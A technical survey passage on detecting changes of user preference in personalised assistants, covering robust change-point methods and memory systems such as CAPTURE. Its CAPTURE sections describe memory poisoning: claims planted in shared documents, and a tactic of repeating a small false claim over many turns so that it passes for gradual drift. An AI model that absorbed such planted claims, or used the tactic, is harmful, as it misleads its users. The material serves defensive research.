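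Waiting for repetition means the manager has to correct three drafts written for her old preferences. After a complete reversal, these drafts reduce her utility by 8.4. An outlier in the middle of the run restarts the count, but this raises the average wait only to 3.3 edits.

*Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar rule with $k$ = 2. When its method makes an unusually large prediction error, it waits for the next error. If that one is normal, the method labels the first observation an outlier. Otherwise it passes the observation to a detector that raises an alarm when errors stay high. An alarm also resets the threshold for outliers, so the threshold can't stay at a level that suits only the old data. But the method then needs a full window of new data to fit its next model, which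 would be slow if the window were 100 edits long.

### How many agreeing corrections are enough

The right $k$ depends on how long the assistant has to go without a false alarm. If a fraction $p$ of edits are outliers, the chance of a false alarm in $T$ rounds is at most about $Tp^k$. To keep it below $\delta$, the assistant needs

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(T/\delta)}{\ln(1/p)}.$$

For 10,000 rounds, a 1% chance of a false alarm and 5% outliers, this gives 4.6, so the assistant should wait for five in a row.

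Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study the same problem in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, for a stream of numbers whose average jumps once. For very large jumps, their detection delay has the same form as this expression. They also prove lower bounds that match their delays up to powers of logarithms. This match is loose for very large jumps, where the delay is itself a ratio of logarithms, so a somewhat faster method may exist.

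With normally distributed noise, the delay is inversely proportional to the square of the jump's size until the jump reaches about $\sqrt{\ln(1/p)}$ standard deviations (1.7 for 5% outliers, leaving out constants). Beyond that, larger jumps are no faster to detect, because any single edit could be a mistake. Without outliers, a single edit could be enough to detect a huge jump. No method can reliably detect a jump smaller than roughly $p\sqrt{\ln(1/p)}$ standard deviations, because outliers can imitate it. In the email-length example, where the noise has a standard deviation of 10 words, that limit is about one word.

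### When bad corrections come in bursts

Tang and colleagues' model allows outliers of any size but requires them to be independent. Suppose 5% of edits are still bad, but each bad edit has an 80% chance of being followed by another, so bursts last five edits on average. The table shows the average number of edits between runs of $k$ bad ones.

| Bad edits in a row | 5% bad, independent | 10% bad, independent | 5% bad, in bursts |
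|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 420 | 110 | 125 |
| 3 | 8,420 | 1,110 | 156 |
| 4 | 168,420 | 11,110 | 195 |

Each extra edit the assistant waits for makes false alarms 10 or 20 times rarer if outliers are independent, but reduces them by a quarter at most if outliers come in bursts. With bursts, the assistant would have to wait for 21 edits in a row to make false alarms as rare as three in a row would with independent outliers. Checking whether the edits agree with each other doesn't help much either, since edits in a burst often have the same cause.

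If a colleague uses the manager's account for a week and edits 50 drafts to suit his own taste, a rule with $k = 3$ adopts his preferences after three edits. That may be fine while he is there, but when the manager returns, she has to correct three drafts before the assistant changes back. Setting $k$ to 51 would avoid this, but the assistant would then write 51 wrong drafts after every real change of mind. Until the manager returns, the assistant can't tell from the edits alone whether the change is lasting.

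### Charging for every change-point

Counting in a row treats each edit as either surprising or not. Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, instead compare complete explanations of the history. An explanation divides the observations into stretches, each with its own level $\theta$. Its cost is

$$\sum_{\text{stretches}} \left[ \beta + \min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \min\left\{ (y_i - \theta)^2,\; K^2 \right\} \right],$$

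where the inner sum covers the observations $y_i$ in one stretch. An observation costs its squared distance from the level, up to a cap of $K^2$. Each stretch also costs a fixed penalty $\beta$, so adding a change-point pays off only if it makes the data fit much better. (Fearnhead and Rigaill call the capped loss the biweight loss, but it differs from Tukey's smooth biweight in the previous section.)

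In the email example, length is measured in units of 10 words above 100, and the noise has standard deviation 1. Let $K$ = 3 and $\beta$ = 18, which is about $2 \ln T$ for 10,000 edits, a common choice. When the manager pastes in a report of 1,100 words, $y$ is 100. Placing the report in its own stretch requires two change-points, one before and one after, which add a penalty of 36. Leaving it in the old stretch adds 10,000 under uncapped squared loss and 396 under Huber's loss, the one that matches clipping at 2, so both losses lead to two false change-points. With the cap, leaving it there adds only 9, so the report stays in the old stretch.

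Fearnhead and Rigaill prove that every unbounded loss fails in this way if the outlier is extreme enough. *Bernstein Polynomial Processes for Continuous Time Change Detection* (2025) describes the same problem and assumes heavy-tailed noise to reduce it. The loss from an outlier then grows only logarithmically, but still without limit. Under a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, an email of about 1,660 words or more would produce a loss above 36.

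A lasting change can still outweigh the penalty, because the capped losses add up. If the manager starts to want 200 words, each new edit adds a loss of 9 under the old level, but only about 1 under a new level that fits the new edits. The first edit after the change adds no loss under the new level, since that level can match it exactly.

| Similar edits after the change | Cost without a change-point | Cost with one |
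|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 18 |
| 2 | 18 | 19 |
| 3 | 27 | 20 |
| 4 | 36 | 21 |

The method declares the change after three edits, whereas the rejecting rule with the same cutoff in practice never accepted it. In general, if the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the jump is well beyond $K$, a change becomes worth declaring after about

$$m > \frac{\beta - \sigma^2}{K^2 - \sigma^2}$$

consistent observations. However large the jump, no stretch can be as short as $\beta/K^2$ observations or shorter. Merging such a stretch with its neighbour would save $\beta$ and add at most $K^2$ per observation.

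The edits also have to agree. If the manager sent emails of 1,100, 300 and 700 words by mistake, a new level could fit only one of them, so adding a change-point would raise the total penalty from 27 to 36. Fearnhead and Rigaill contrast this with older robust tests that add up clipped errors. Those tests give about the same result for three scattered values as for three similar ones, if all are far off on the same side.

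The assistant could ignore the colleague's week of 50 edits by raising $\beta$ to 450, but it would then need 57 edits to accept a real change. This is the same trade-off as with the counting rule.

### Consistency and tests of the capped cost

Fearnhead and Rigaill prove that their method finds the correct number of change-points, and places each within a distance of order $\ln n$ of the truth, with probability approaching 1 as the number of observations $n$ grows. The penalty must grow at least as fast as $\ln n$ but more slowly than $n$. The noise need not have a finite variance, and for noise with a single peak at zero, the main condition on the cap holds even if almost 40% of observations lie beyond it. The theorem assumes independent noise and a fixed number of changes, so the stretches between changes grow longer as data accumulate. It therefore doesn't cover bursts of noise or a manager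 who changes her mind every month.

The method was motivated by data from a probe lowered into a borehole. The probe's readings change suddenly when it reaches a new layer of rock, but it also malfunctions for short periods and records very low values. With $K$ at two standard deviations and $\beta$ at 70 times the variance, the method detected all the obvious changes and flagged none of the malfunctions as changes. The formula above predicts a delay of about 23 observations for these settings. When Fearnhead and Rigaill processed the data in order, the delays were 21 to 27 observations, except for the final, less pronounced change, which took 40 to detect.

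In another test, people walked around a wireless device before somebody tampered with it. Fearnhead and Rigaill chose $K$ so that no stretch could be shorter than 20 seconds. In all six signals they examined, the method detected only the tampering, which happened 22 minutes into the recording. By setting this minimum, they in effect assumed that harmless disturbances last less than 20 seconds. An assistant would need a similar assumption about how long bursts of bad edits last.

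They also simulated DNA measurements by resampling real data from tumours. The capped cost generally detected changes better than removing outliers first and then using squared errors. This result supports deciding about outliers and changes together, because a filter that runs first may remove evidence of a change.

The method did poorly in one simulation where the data alternated between levels in stretches only slightly longer than the minimum. It could treat every second stretch as a run of outliers. A manager who often switched between two kinds of email could cause the same error if the assistant's features didn't distinguish the two kinds.

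### An online version in FOCuS

The FOCuS detector of Romano and colleagues, which tests for every size of change at once, also has a version with capped losses. After each observation, it compares the best fit using a single level for the whole history with the best fit that includes a change, and raises an alarm when the difference is large enough.

Romano and colleagues tested this version on records of processor use from Amazon servers, in which isolated spikes were common and experts had marked the abnormal periods. They used the first 15% of each record to set the cap and the threshold. The detector had higher precision (0.58 against 0.50) and recall (0.82 against 0.76) than Numenta HTM, a neural-network method that had been the best on these data. It raised 7 false alarms, compared with 13 for HTM, but was usually slightly slower to detect a real problem. The scoring was lenient, since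 an alarm counted as correct if it came within 5% of the record's length on either side of the marked time.

Both capped methods track a single number. An assistant could run one detector per feature and combine their scores, but it would also have to account for partial edits. If the manager moves each draft only halfway to what she wants, her edits match as long as the drafts stay the same, but start to differ once the assistant adapts.

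### SRA: dropping large updates

Fukushima, Nitanda and Yamanishi (2020), in *Online Robust and Adaptive Learning from Data Streams*, study the trade-off between robustness and adaptivity without an explicit test for change. Their algorithm, SRA, makes ordinary gradual updates with step size $\rho$, but skips any update whose length, before scaling by $\rho$, exceeds a threshold $b$. Applied to the email lengths, SRA is the rejecting rule.

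Their main result limits the average squared length of the update that the true data would call for, which is zero once the estimate has settled. With a constant step size, the limit after $n$ rounds has the form

$$C_0 + C_1 \int_b^{\infty} e^{-z^2/M^2}\, dz + \frac{C_2}{\rho (n+1)} + C_3\, \rho \left[ (1-p)\sigma^2 + p \min(dU^2, b^2) \right].$$

Here $p$ is the share of outliers, which Fukushima and colleagues assume to be spread evenly between $-U$ and $U$ in each of $d$ dimensions. $M$ describes how widely the updates vary, and $\sigma^2$ describes the noise in the true data. The integral measures the error from discarding good data, and it falls as $b$ rises. The next term measures the error from slow learning, which larger steps reduce. The last term measures the error from noise and from outliers that pass the threshold, which smaller steps and a lower threshold reduce.

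Fukushima and colleagues link the two settings by

$$\rho = \frac{C\, e^{-b^2/M^2}}{p\, b},$$

where $C$ is another constant, so a learner that accepts larger updates should take smaller steps. They present this as the best step size for a given threshold. But the formula follows from minimising the limit over $b$, so it actually gives the best threshold for a given step size. The slow-learning term doesn't contain $b$ and has no influence on the result, so the formula does not take into account how quickly the learner recovers.

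With a constant step size, the limit doesn't depend on when a change happens, which Fukushima and colleagues take as a guarantee of adaptivity. The guarantee holds only if the data after the change still satisfy the theorem's assumptions. If the manager's preferred length jumps by 10 and $b$ is 3, SRA skips nearly all her edits. The assumptions would then hold only if $M$ were so large that the limit guaranteed little.

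The experiments don't test such a jump either. In the simplest one, 20,000 numbers came from two clusters centred on 0.5 and −0.5, with 1% outliers between −20 and 20. Halfway through, the centres moved to 1 and −1. A threshold of 3 worked best. A threshold of 1 did about as well before the change but worse after it. Each centre moved by only 0.5, so almost all the new data passed a threshold of 3.

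SRA's squared error in the two centres was about 0.01 both before and after the change. Three other online learning methods had errors of about 0.5 before and 2.0 after. A method that placed both centres at zero would have the same errors, so the three methods had apparently failed to separate the clusters even before the change. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how well the methods adapt.

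Fukushima and colleagues also used the borehole data, with change-points marked by five people. One person marked 2 changes and another marked 17. On a scale where 1 is perfect, SRA scored between 0.70 and 0.80 depending on whose marks were used, beating the best rival each time by at most 0.04. Fukushima and colleagues acknowledge that SRA's scores alone could not separate outliers from real changes in one part of the record.

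More recent work often handles outliers and real changes with separate components. Wang and colleagues use one channel for outliers and another for drift. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) has one chapter on a method for abrupt and gradual changes, and another on an update rule that is provably robust to outliers.

### Keeping the old and the new hypothesis

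After a surprising edit, an assistant can keep its old estimate of the user's preferences unchanged, start a second one from that edit, and see which better predicts the edits that follow. This lets it learn from the edit without discarding the old estimate.

Suppose the manager changes her mind before any given edit with probability 0.001. An edit that contradicts her old preferences has probability 0.05 if they still hold and 0.95 if they have changed, so each such edit multiplies the odds of a change by 19. If the assistant considers only whether her old preferences still hold or have changed, the probability of a real change rises as follows.

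| Surprising edits in a row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a real change | 2% | 27% | 87% | 99% |

An edit that fits the old preferences divides the odds of a change by 19. After three surprising edits and one ordinary one, the probability of a change is back to 27%, but the counting rule would already have switched.

Fearnhead and Rigaill's algorithm uses the same idea for every possible level at once. For each level $\theta$ that might now apply, it stores $Q_t(\theta)$, the lowest cost of any explanation that ends at that level:

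$$Q_t(\theta) = \min\left\{ Q_{t-1}(\theta),\; \min_{\theta'} Q_{t-1}(\theta') + \beta \right\} + \min\left\{ (y_t - \theta)^2,\; K^2 \right\}.$$

The first option in the outer brackets continues the same level, and the second starts a new one and adds a penalty of $\beta$. Because the old level stays available, the algorithm can withdraw a change it has declared. In the email-length example, it accepts the new length after three long emails, when the total penalty is 20 for the new level and 27 for the old one. If the manager's next two emails have about 100 words, they add 18 to the new level's total but only 2 to the old level's. The totals are now 38 and 29, so the algorithm reclassifies the three long emails as outliers. The calculation takes about four seconds for a million observations on a laptop.

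An assistant that restarts from zero can't do this. A false alarm does much less harm if the assistant keeps the old estimate, particularly when there are many features. Three edits provide little information about a hundred weights, so the second estimate should probably start as a copy of the old one and then learn with larger steps. The disputed edits should update only the second estimate until the evidence favours one of the two estimates. Otherwise they would move the old estimate away from preferences that the manager may still have.

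Until then, the assistant still has to write drafts. Averaging the two estimates could be worse than choosing one, since opposite preferences cancel out. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the assistant should use the more probable estimate, which means switching after the third surprising edit.

Storing both estimates also helps with the colleague's week. The assistant still adopts his preferences after a few edits, but it can restore its estimate of the manager's preferences when she returns and keep his for his next visit. *Bayesian online collective anomaly and change point detection in fine-grained time series* (2025) treats runs of unusual observations as a category separate from change-points. An assistant that did the same could expect such an episode to end, but it would still need to assume how long episodes usually last.

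### What waiting costs

How long the rule takes to respond depends on how often the assistant writes drafts and how often the manager corrects the bad ones. If the assistant writes one report to the board each month, three corrections take at least three months. If she corrects only one bad draft in ten and sends the others as they are, she receives 30 bad drafts on average by the third correction, which raises the loss after a complete reversal from 8.4 to 84.

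The rule also has to specify how unedited drafts affect the count. If each one resets it, the same manager would need about 1,110 drafts to produce three edits in a row. If unedited drafts don't count, the assistant ignores the best sign that an earlier edit was a slip. Weighing the two hypotheses avoids this choice, because an unedited draft can count as weak evidence for the old preferences if the manager often leaves bad drafts alone, and as strong evidence if she rarely does.

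How long the assistant waits should also depend on which mistake is worse. After one surprising edit, the odds of a real change are about 1 to 53, so the assistant should act on a single edit only if missing a real change would be more than 53 times as bad as following a slip. If following a slip would be 100 times as bad as missing a change, it should wait for four edits, when the odds of a real change reach 130 to 1.

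For example, suppose the assistant sends some replies without showing them to the manager first, and she deletes a confidential price from a draft. If she no longer wants to share such prices, each further reply that includes one does damage she can't undo, while leaving a price out by mistake only means she has to add one line. The assistant should therefore stop including confidential prices immediately. If she adds a confidential price to a draft, the assistant should treat that as an exception until she has done it several times.

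## Can the source, the scope or a question to the person settle it sooner?

If a manager answers reliably, an assistant that asks her a question may need only one or two corrections, instead of three or more, to tell whether her preference has changed. Knowing who wrote a statement helps the assistant ignore other people's text, but it doesn't help it tell the manager's slip from a change of mind, because both come from her. Checking the scope helps when a correction is sincere but applies only to some emails.

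Several personalised assistants from 2026 use this kind of information. Most read messages and store notes about the user instead of adjusting a preference vector, so the regret bounds for coactive learning don't apply to them directly.

### What recency and source can tell apart

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) studies an assistant that keeps a long-term memory of its user and then receives a statement that contradicts it. The user may have changed her mind, she may be sarcastic, or someone else may have planted a false claim about her in a document the assistant reads. To help tell these cases apart, the assistant can easily check how long ago the user last confirmed the stored preference, and whether the new statement came from her own messages, a retrieved document, a shared file or another tool.

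For any rule that reads only these two clues, Hossain and colleagues prove that in the worst case

$$\text{rate of accepting false updates} + \text{rate of rejecting real ones} \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here δ measures how well false updates can be distinguished from real ones using the two clues. It is 0 if both kinds look identical and 1 if they never look alike. In the worst case, the false updates are those that most resemble real ones.

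The proof is short. Let $d(\varphi)$ be the probability that the rule accepts an update with clues $\varphi$. The two error rates then add up to

$$1 - \sum_{\varphi} d(\varphi) \left[ P_{\text{real}}(\varphi) - P_{\text{false}}(\varphi) \right].$$

The sum is largest when the rule accepts exactly the updates whose clues are more common among real changes. That maximum is the total variation distance between the two distributions, and δ is the smallest such distance a manipulator can achieve.

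Suppose 70% of the manager's real changes arrive in messages she typed and 30% in meeting notes she shared, while 40% of false updates arrive in her messages and 60% in notes. The distance is 0.3, so the two error rates must add up to at least 70%. Trusting only her messages gives exactly 70%, because that rule accepts 40% of the false updates and rejects 30% of the real changes.

Hossain and colleagues apply the bound only to planted claims, but the proof works for any two kinds of update, so it also suggests that these clues help little with slips. An email the manager pasted in by mistake and one that reflects a new preference both come from her account, and either can follow a long quiet period. The distance between the two kinds of update is therefore close to zero, and the error rates add up to nearly 100%, about the same as tossing a coin.

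Hossain and colleagues prove that reading the full history, as well as an update's recency and source, never makes the best possible rule worse against a given manipulator. It makes the rule better if updates with the same recency and source should sometimes be judged differently because of the rest of the history. For instance, the user may have recently revised the same preference, or may have switched back and forth before.

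They tested this on 480 matched pairs of real and planted updates. Using only recency and source, the lowest possible total error was an estimated 66.46%. A filter that trusted only the user's own messages had exactly this total, accepting 20.83% of false updates and rejecting 45.63% of real ones. A separate classifier that read the whole history had a total of about 33%. These figures describe the planted claims in one dataset, so they don't show how large the error could be in the worst case.

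### When a question is worth asking

The bound covers only rules that have to decide with the information they already have. An assistant can also ask, and Hossain and colleagues work out when this pays off. Let $q$ be the probability that the change is real, $\kappa$ the cost of a question as a fraction of the cost of a wrong decision, and $\varepsilon$ the probability that the answer is wrong. An assistant that acts on the answer should ask when

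$$\min(q,\, 1-q) > \kappa + \varepsilon.$$

The left side is the chance of being wrong without asking, and the right side is the penalty for asking plus the chance of being wrong afterwards.

In the earlier example of keeping two hypotheses, the probability of a real change was 2% after one surprising edit, 27% after two and 87% after three. If asking a question is a tenth as bad as making a wrong decision, and the manager answers wrongly 5% of the time, the assistant should ask whenever the probability is between 15% and 85%, so it asks after the second edit. The probability then rises to 87% if she confirms the change or falls to 2% if she denies it.

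In that example, the question replaces only one bad draft, because an answer that is wrong 5% of the time provides exactly as much evidence as another edit. If she answered wrongly only once in a thousand times, a "yes" after the first edit would raise the probability of a real change to 95%. Asking at that point would still be worthwhile only if the question were less than about 2% as bad as a wrong decision, since 98% of such edits are slips.

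The result assumes that the answer is equally reliable whether the change is real or not. That assumption fails when a colleague uses the manager's account for a week. If the assistant asks whether the new style should stay, the colleague may well say yes, and the answer would be wrong exactly when the assistant needs it. Hossain and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that nobody can corrupt the answer. They also acknowledge that their definition of a real change is somewhat circular, because it depends partly on what the user confirms.

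In simulations by Hossain and colleagues, answers were wrong 8% of the time, and delaying a reply by one turn to ask a question reduced its measured usefulness by 0.094. The sum, 0.174, is well below 0.332, the estimated error of the best rule that uses only recency and source. They call this comparison illustrative because the loss from a delay may not be on the same scale as the loss from a wrong decision.

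### Six responses to a contradiction

In the CAPTURE system, a small language model first turns each message or document into a claim with a scope and an expected duration. A second model, called the authenticity gate, combines the claim with a summary of the history and gives a probability to each of six options for handling the update, rather than just accepting or rejecting it.

| Option | Effect on the memory | Example |
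|---|---|---|
| Keep | None | The manager writes "lovely, another novel" about a long draft, and the memory already lists short emails |
| Add | Stores a new preference | She asks for deadlines in bold, which the memory doesn't cover |
| Narrow in scope | Limits an old preference to some situations | She wants longer emails, but only to clients who have complained |
| Revise | Replaces the old preference | She says repeatedly that she wants long emails from now on |
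| Quarantine | Stores the claim without using it | Somebody's meeting notes mention that she now likes long emails |
| Ask | Depends on the answer | She writes "longer, please", which could mean this email or all of them |

The summary of the history also changes between messages, so nine days of silence affect it differently from nine minutes. If the user doesn't confirm a stored preference, confidence in it halves in about 69 days for a long-term preference, 7 days for a preference for one context, and a day and a half for a short-term goal.

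To overwrite a long-term preference, CAPTURE still needs two messages from the user in separate sessions, or three in one session, and the gate must be at least 80% confident about each. This is close to waiting for several agreeing corrections in a row, except that the assistant can meanwhile narrow the preference's scope or ask the user.

A quarantined claim doesn't influence drafts until something confirms it. After 14 days without confirmation, the system removes it from active memory. This is sensible for a stray remark, but it assumes that the relevant situation comes up often. If the manager changes what she wants in her monthly report to the board and the gate quarantines her first correction, the claim expires before the next report. The same could happen every month until she states the change explicitly. Hossain and colleagues' test was unlikely to reveal this problem, because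 half of the gaps between events were shorter than about 8 hours and none was longer than 14 days.

The rule for asking also differs from the theorem. CAPTURE asks when the probabilities of the six options are spread out enough, using an entropy threshold of 1.24. An even split between two options has an entropy of only 0.69, so the system would not ask if keeping the old preference and revising it each had a probability of one half, although the theorem makes a question most valuable in that case. It asks only if the uncertainty extends over at least four options. The threshold was set to allow at most one question per twelve interactions, not based on how bad a mistake would be.

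### Results on the synthetic benchmark

Hossain and colleagues used language models to write a benchmark of 2,400 conversations, each 12 to 20 turns long. Each of the 480 simulated users had five conversations. In one, the user's preferences stayed the same, and in another they changed abruptly, gradually, repeatedly or only in certain contexts. The other three contained, respectively, harmless ambiguity (sarcasm, typing errors or weak hints), planted claims, and requests that conflicted with safety. The test set had 480 conversations from 96 users who did not appear in the training data.

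| Method | Genuine updates followed | Benign non-updates admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Recency rule | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Source filter | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| Baseline with the same training labels | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% |

A benign non-update is a harmless message that should not change the memory, such as a sarcastic remark. The recency rule follows slightly more real changes than CAPTURE but accepts more than four times as many benign non-updates. The source filter is worse than CAPTURE on both measures. It accepts a user's own sarcasm and rejects a real change that arrives in a shared summary.

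Even 8.9% can be a lot if real changes are rare. CAPTURE made the evidence for 88.2% of real changes available for later replies, so if there were ten misleading remarks for every real change, about half of the updates in its memory would be false. The share would be about 81% for the recency rule and about 71% for the source filter.

After an abrupt change, CAPTURE and the recency rule had the same average regret, 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. CAPTURE had lower regret after gradual changes (0.23 against 0.28), when users returned to an earlier preference (0.31 against 0.39) and when they had different preferences in different contexts (0.28 against 0.35). When preferences differed by context, narrowing the scope was usually the right response. CAPTURE chose it 71% of the time, while a method that replaces old preferences with new ones chose it 4% of the time.

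Most of the real changes that CAPTURE missed were hinted at by users but not stated. That is a bad sign for learning from edits, since a manager who lengthens an email and returns it without comment hasn't stated a change in preference either.

CAPTURE followed 11.5% of planted claims, compared with 20.0% for the source filter. When the manipulation was tailored to CAPTURE, its rate rose to 24.7%, and the difference from the source filter (22.1%) was no longer statistically significant. About a fifth of the successful attempts repeated a small false claim over many turns, which looks much like gradual drift. Hossain and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem.

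### How much the design itself contributes

Unlike the recency rule and source filter, CAPTURE learned from examples labelled with the correct response. Hossain and colleagues therefore trained a baseline on the same labels. This baseline also received the full history and the time between messages and could ask questions, but it had no separate layers for long-term, contextual and short-term preferences.

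A language model compared each method's replies with those of an assistant without personalisation. It picked CAPTURE's replies 71.5% of the time and the baseline's 69.3%. The best method without these labels reached 66.1%, so more than half of CAPTURE's lead over that method came from the training data. On 720 events that people had labelled independently, CAPTURE was only slightly better than the baseline at choosing the right option, and the difference could have been due to chance.

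Questions had a modest effect. Without them, CAPTURE followed 3.6 percentage points fewer real changes. The best method without labels followed 81.5% of real changes, which rose to 82.4% when it could ask questions about as often as CAPTURE.

### CAPTURE on other people's data

HorizonBench is an independent benchmark with 360 simulated users whose preferences change over about six months. Hossain and colleagues ran CAPTURE on it without further training. The benchmark doesn't allow questions, so the system quarantined a claim whenever it would otherwise have asked one.

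With no planted claims in the data, CAPTURE revised preferences about as accurately as the recency rule, which trusts the latest statement (0.78 against 0.79). The source filter scored 0.57, lower than an assistant that kept the whole history (0.72). CAPTURE was better at resolving contradictions, scoring 0.72 against 0.58 for the recency rule and 0.68 for the baseline with the same labels.

The second test used real conversations. Forty people each had four to six sessions with a neutral assistant over two to three weeks. After each session, they reviewed every preference the software had extracted and labelled it genuine, temporary, specific to a context or incorrect. The researchers then replayed these histories to each system, planting claims that the participants never saw. The judge preferred CAPTURE's replies 67.5% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the baseline with the same labels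 and 60.5% for the recency rule.

These results are encouraging but probably somewhat too favourable. The replay answered CAPTURE's questions with the participants' stored labels, so the answers always matched the labels. Participants labelled only the preferences that the software had found, so changes it overlooked don't count as misses. And because everyone had talked to the same neutral assistant, the replay can't show how people would have reacted to CAPTURE's own mistakes and questions.

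Hossain and colleagues list further limitations. They consider the synthetic benchmark's absolute numbers useful only for comparing methods, and people checked only 300 of its conversations. The researchers tuned the question budget on their own data, and 40 participants are too few to compare subgroups.

### Training only on what looks like drift

*SPRInG* selects which of a user's texts to learn from. It gives each user a small set of additional model weights, called an adapter, and updates it periodically. For each new text, it compares the average log-probability per word or word part under the base model, $\log p_{\text{base}}$, with that under the model including the adapter, $\log p_{\text{adap}}$. The score at the default setting is

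$$S = \left( \log p_{\text{base}} - \log p_{\text{adap}} \right) + \log p_{\text{base}}.$$

The part in brackets is high if the adapter has not yet learned the pattern. The last term is meant to exclude garbled text, to which the base model assigns low probability. The adapter then trains on the 30% of texts with the highest scores. NS-DPO weights data by age rather than content.

Three emails with made-up probabilities show what the score favours.

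| Email | $\log p_{\text{base}}$ | $\log p_{\text{adap}}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New style, in ordinary English | −2.0 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| Old style | −2.0 | −1.2 | −2.8 |
| New style, full of private abbreviations | −5.0 | −5.5 | −4.5 |

If the manager switches to long, friendly emails in ordinary English, they rank first and the adapter learns from them. If she switches to terse notes full of her own abbreviations, they rank below even her old style, so filtering by score can remove a large and sincere change. A well-written email she pasted in by mistake would score as high as the long, friendly ones. The score measures how ordinary the text is, so it doesn't distinguish slips from changes of mind.

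The 30% share is also fixed. If the manager's preferences stay the same, the system still trains on 30% of her texts as if they showed drift, and if everything changes, it ignores the other 70%.

The evaluation measured word overlap between the generated text and what the person wrote, on a scale from 0 to 1. For scientific abstracts, adapters trained on the selected 30% scored 0.324, compared with 0.312 for a random 30% and 0.300 for all texts. For product reviews, the scores were 0.313, 0.312 and 0.309, so selection by drift score made almost no difference. Removing the term for garbled text didn't matter either, probably because the data contained little garbled text.

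A test of abrupt shifts replaced two of the five periods in a researcher's history with another researcher's work, then switched back. The score fell by at most 0.007 compared with the original history. But the system updated on the first 90% of each period, usually about a hundred texts or more, before being evaluated on the rest. The test therefore shows that the system could adapt to a new researcher by the end of a period, but not how long it took. It also didn't include an adapter that kept writing for the first researcher, so it's hard to tell how much adaptation was required.

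### Revising a note after one correction

PAHF, the system in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, keeps a memory of short notes such as "favourite drink: Coke". If an instruction is ambiguous and the memory contains nothing relevant, PAHF asks the user before acting. If the user corrects it afterwards, a language model checks whether the feedback contains a preference worth storing. If so, PAHF rewrites the most similar note, or adds a new one if no note is similar enough.

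One correction can therefore replace an old preference, however large the change, so this design is unlikely to filter out a sincere change that the user states. It has no comparable protection against corrections the user makes by mistake. If instructions are unambiguous and preferences change $K$ times, the accompanying theorem limits the number of mistakes to the order of $K$, but it assumes that each correction reveals what the user really wants. A false correction would cause at least one more wrong action before the user could correct the note.

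The experiments used 40 simulated users for household tasks and 20 for online shopping. After an initial learning phase, every user received a new profile, and the agents had another chance to learn. The table shows how often the agents then succeeded on new tasks without further feedback.

| Agent | Household tasks | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting only | 35.7% | 56.0% |
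| Corrections after acting only | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 68.8% | 70.3% |

In household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse than one with no memory. Once it had stored a clear preference, it detected no ambiguity, so it rarely asked and kept acting on outdated notes. Questions help with a change of mind only if something prompts the agent to ask, such as an edit that contradicts its memory. CAPTURE can ask at that point, whereas PAHF's questions mainly fill gaps in its knowledge.

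### Storing corrections as scoped rules

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns corrections to coding agents into written rules. When a user writes, for example, "clean temporary files before finishing", a language model determines whether the request should last, where it applies and what exceptions it has. The system doesn't make rules from instructions for a single task or from feedback whose meaning or scope remains unclear. Where possible, it also prepares an automatic check that the agent has followed the rule.

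Later feedback can refine or replace a rule if the user's own words support the update, but the system removes an existing requirement only if the user explicitly retracts it. This protects against slips, but the system may never register a sincere change that the user expresses only through edits. Suppose the manager once asked for short emails and now lengthens every draft without comment. She hasn't retracted the old rule, so it could remain in force indefinitely. If she asks for a long email today, that request overrides the rule, but the rule may apply again tomorrow.

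Zhou and colleagues let simulated users correct three models on two sets of tasks, then froze the rules and tested the models on new tasks. TellOnce had the lowest rate of violated preferences in all six combinations of model and task set. In one, it violated preferences on 34.7% of questions, compared with 73.6% for the best alternative. These tests measured whether a correction lasted, not whether the system could follow a change of mind. Zhou and colleagues say they tested rule updates mainly in controlled tests of single components, not in long interactions with repeatedly changing preferences.

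They also examined 32 real transcripts from one person who had used coding agents daily for about two months. They found 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction, and based 19 test tasks on them. Without access to past preferences, six models satisfied 31.6% of the relevant checks on average. The average rose to 55.0% with all the rules written into the prompt, and to 70.1% with scoped rules and explicit checks.

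This result complicates any method that counts repeated corrections. If the manager shortens the tenth draft in a row, her preference may be the same one the assistant stored but failed to follow. Before concluding from repeated edits that her preference has changed, the assistant should check whether the rejected drafts matched the preference it stored.

### Persona drift in dialogue

Shen and colleagues' tutoring system, described earlier, chooses a teaching style anew after each reply, so it has no rules protecting an old preference from being overwritten. It can still miss a sincere change if the classifier misreads the reply or the earlier conversation outweighs it. The lessons were too short to show how often this would happen over a longer period.

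### Where the changes in these tests came from

Most of these tests create their own preference changes, so they can compare how systems respond to a change but can't show how often real people change their minds abruptly.

| Test | People | Origin of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, main benchmark | 96 simulated users | A program chose when preferences changed, and a language model wrote the text |
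| HorizonBench | 360 simulated users | Simulated over about six months |
| *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* | 60 simulated users | Researchers replaced every profile between phases |
| Shen and colleagues | Simulated students | Preferences reversed at a random point in the lesson |
| *SPRInG*, abrupt shift | 20 real writing histories | Researchers inserted another person's texts |
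| *SPRInG*, main test | 200 real writing histories | Natural, with no labels for changes of preference |
| Hossain and colleagues, replay | 40 real people | Natural, over two to three weeks, with labels from the participants |
| Zhou and colleagues, transcripts | One real person | Natural, over about two months, but selected for recurring preferences |

*SPRInG* provides the most natural data, the writing histories of 100 researchers and 100 Amazon reviewers. It divides each person's texts into five consecutive periods and compares the first with the last, using random splits of the same person's texts as a baseline. In the reviews, the difference was 2.7 times the baseline for star ratings, 2.2 times for sentiment and 4.3 times for style. In the researchers' abstracts, it was 7.1 times the baseline for meaning and 2.8 times for style.

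People's writing changes over time, but not necessarily because their preferences do. A researcher may move to a new field, or a reviewer may buy different products. The study does not treat every difference as a change of preference.

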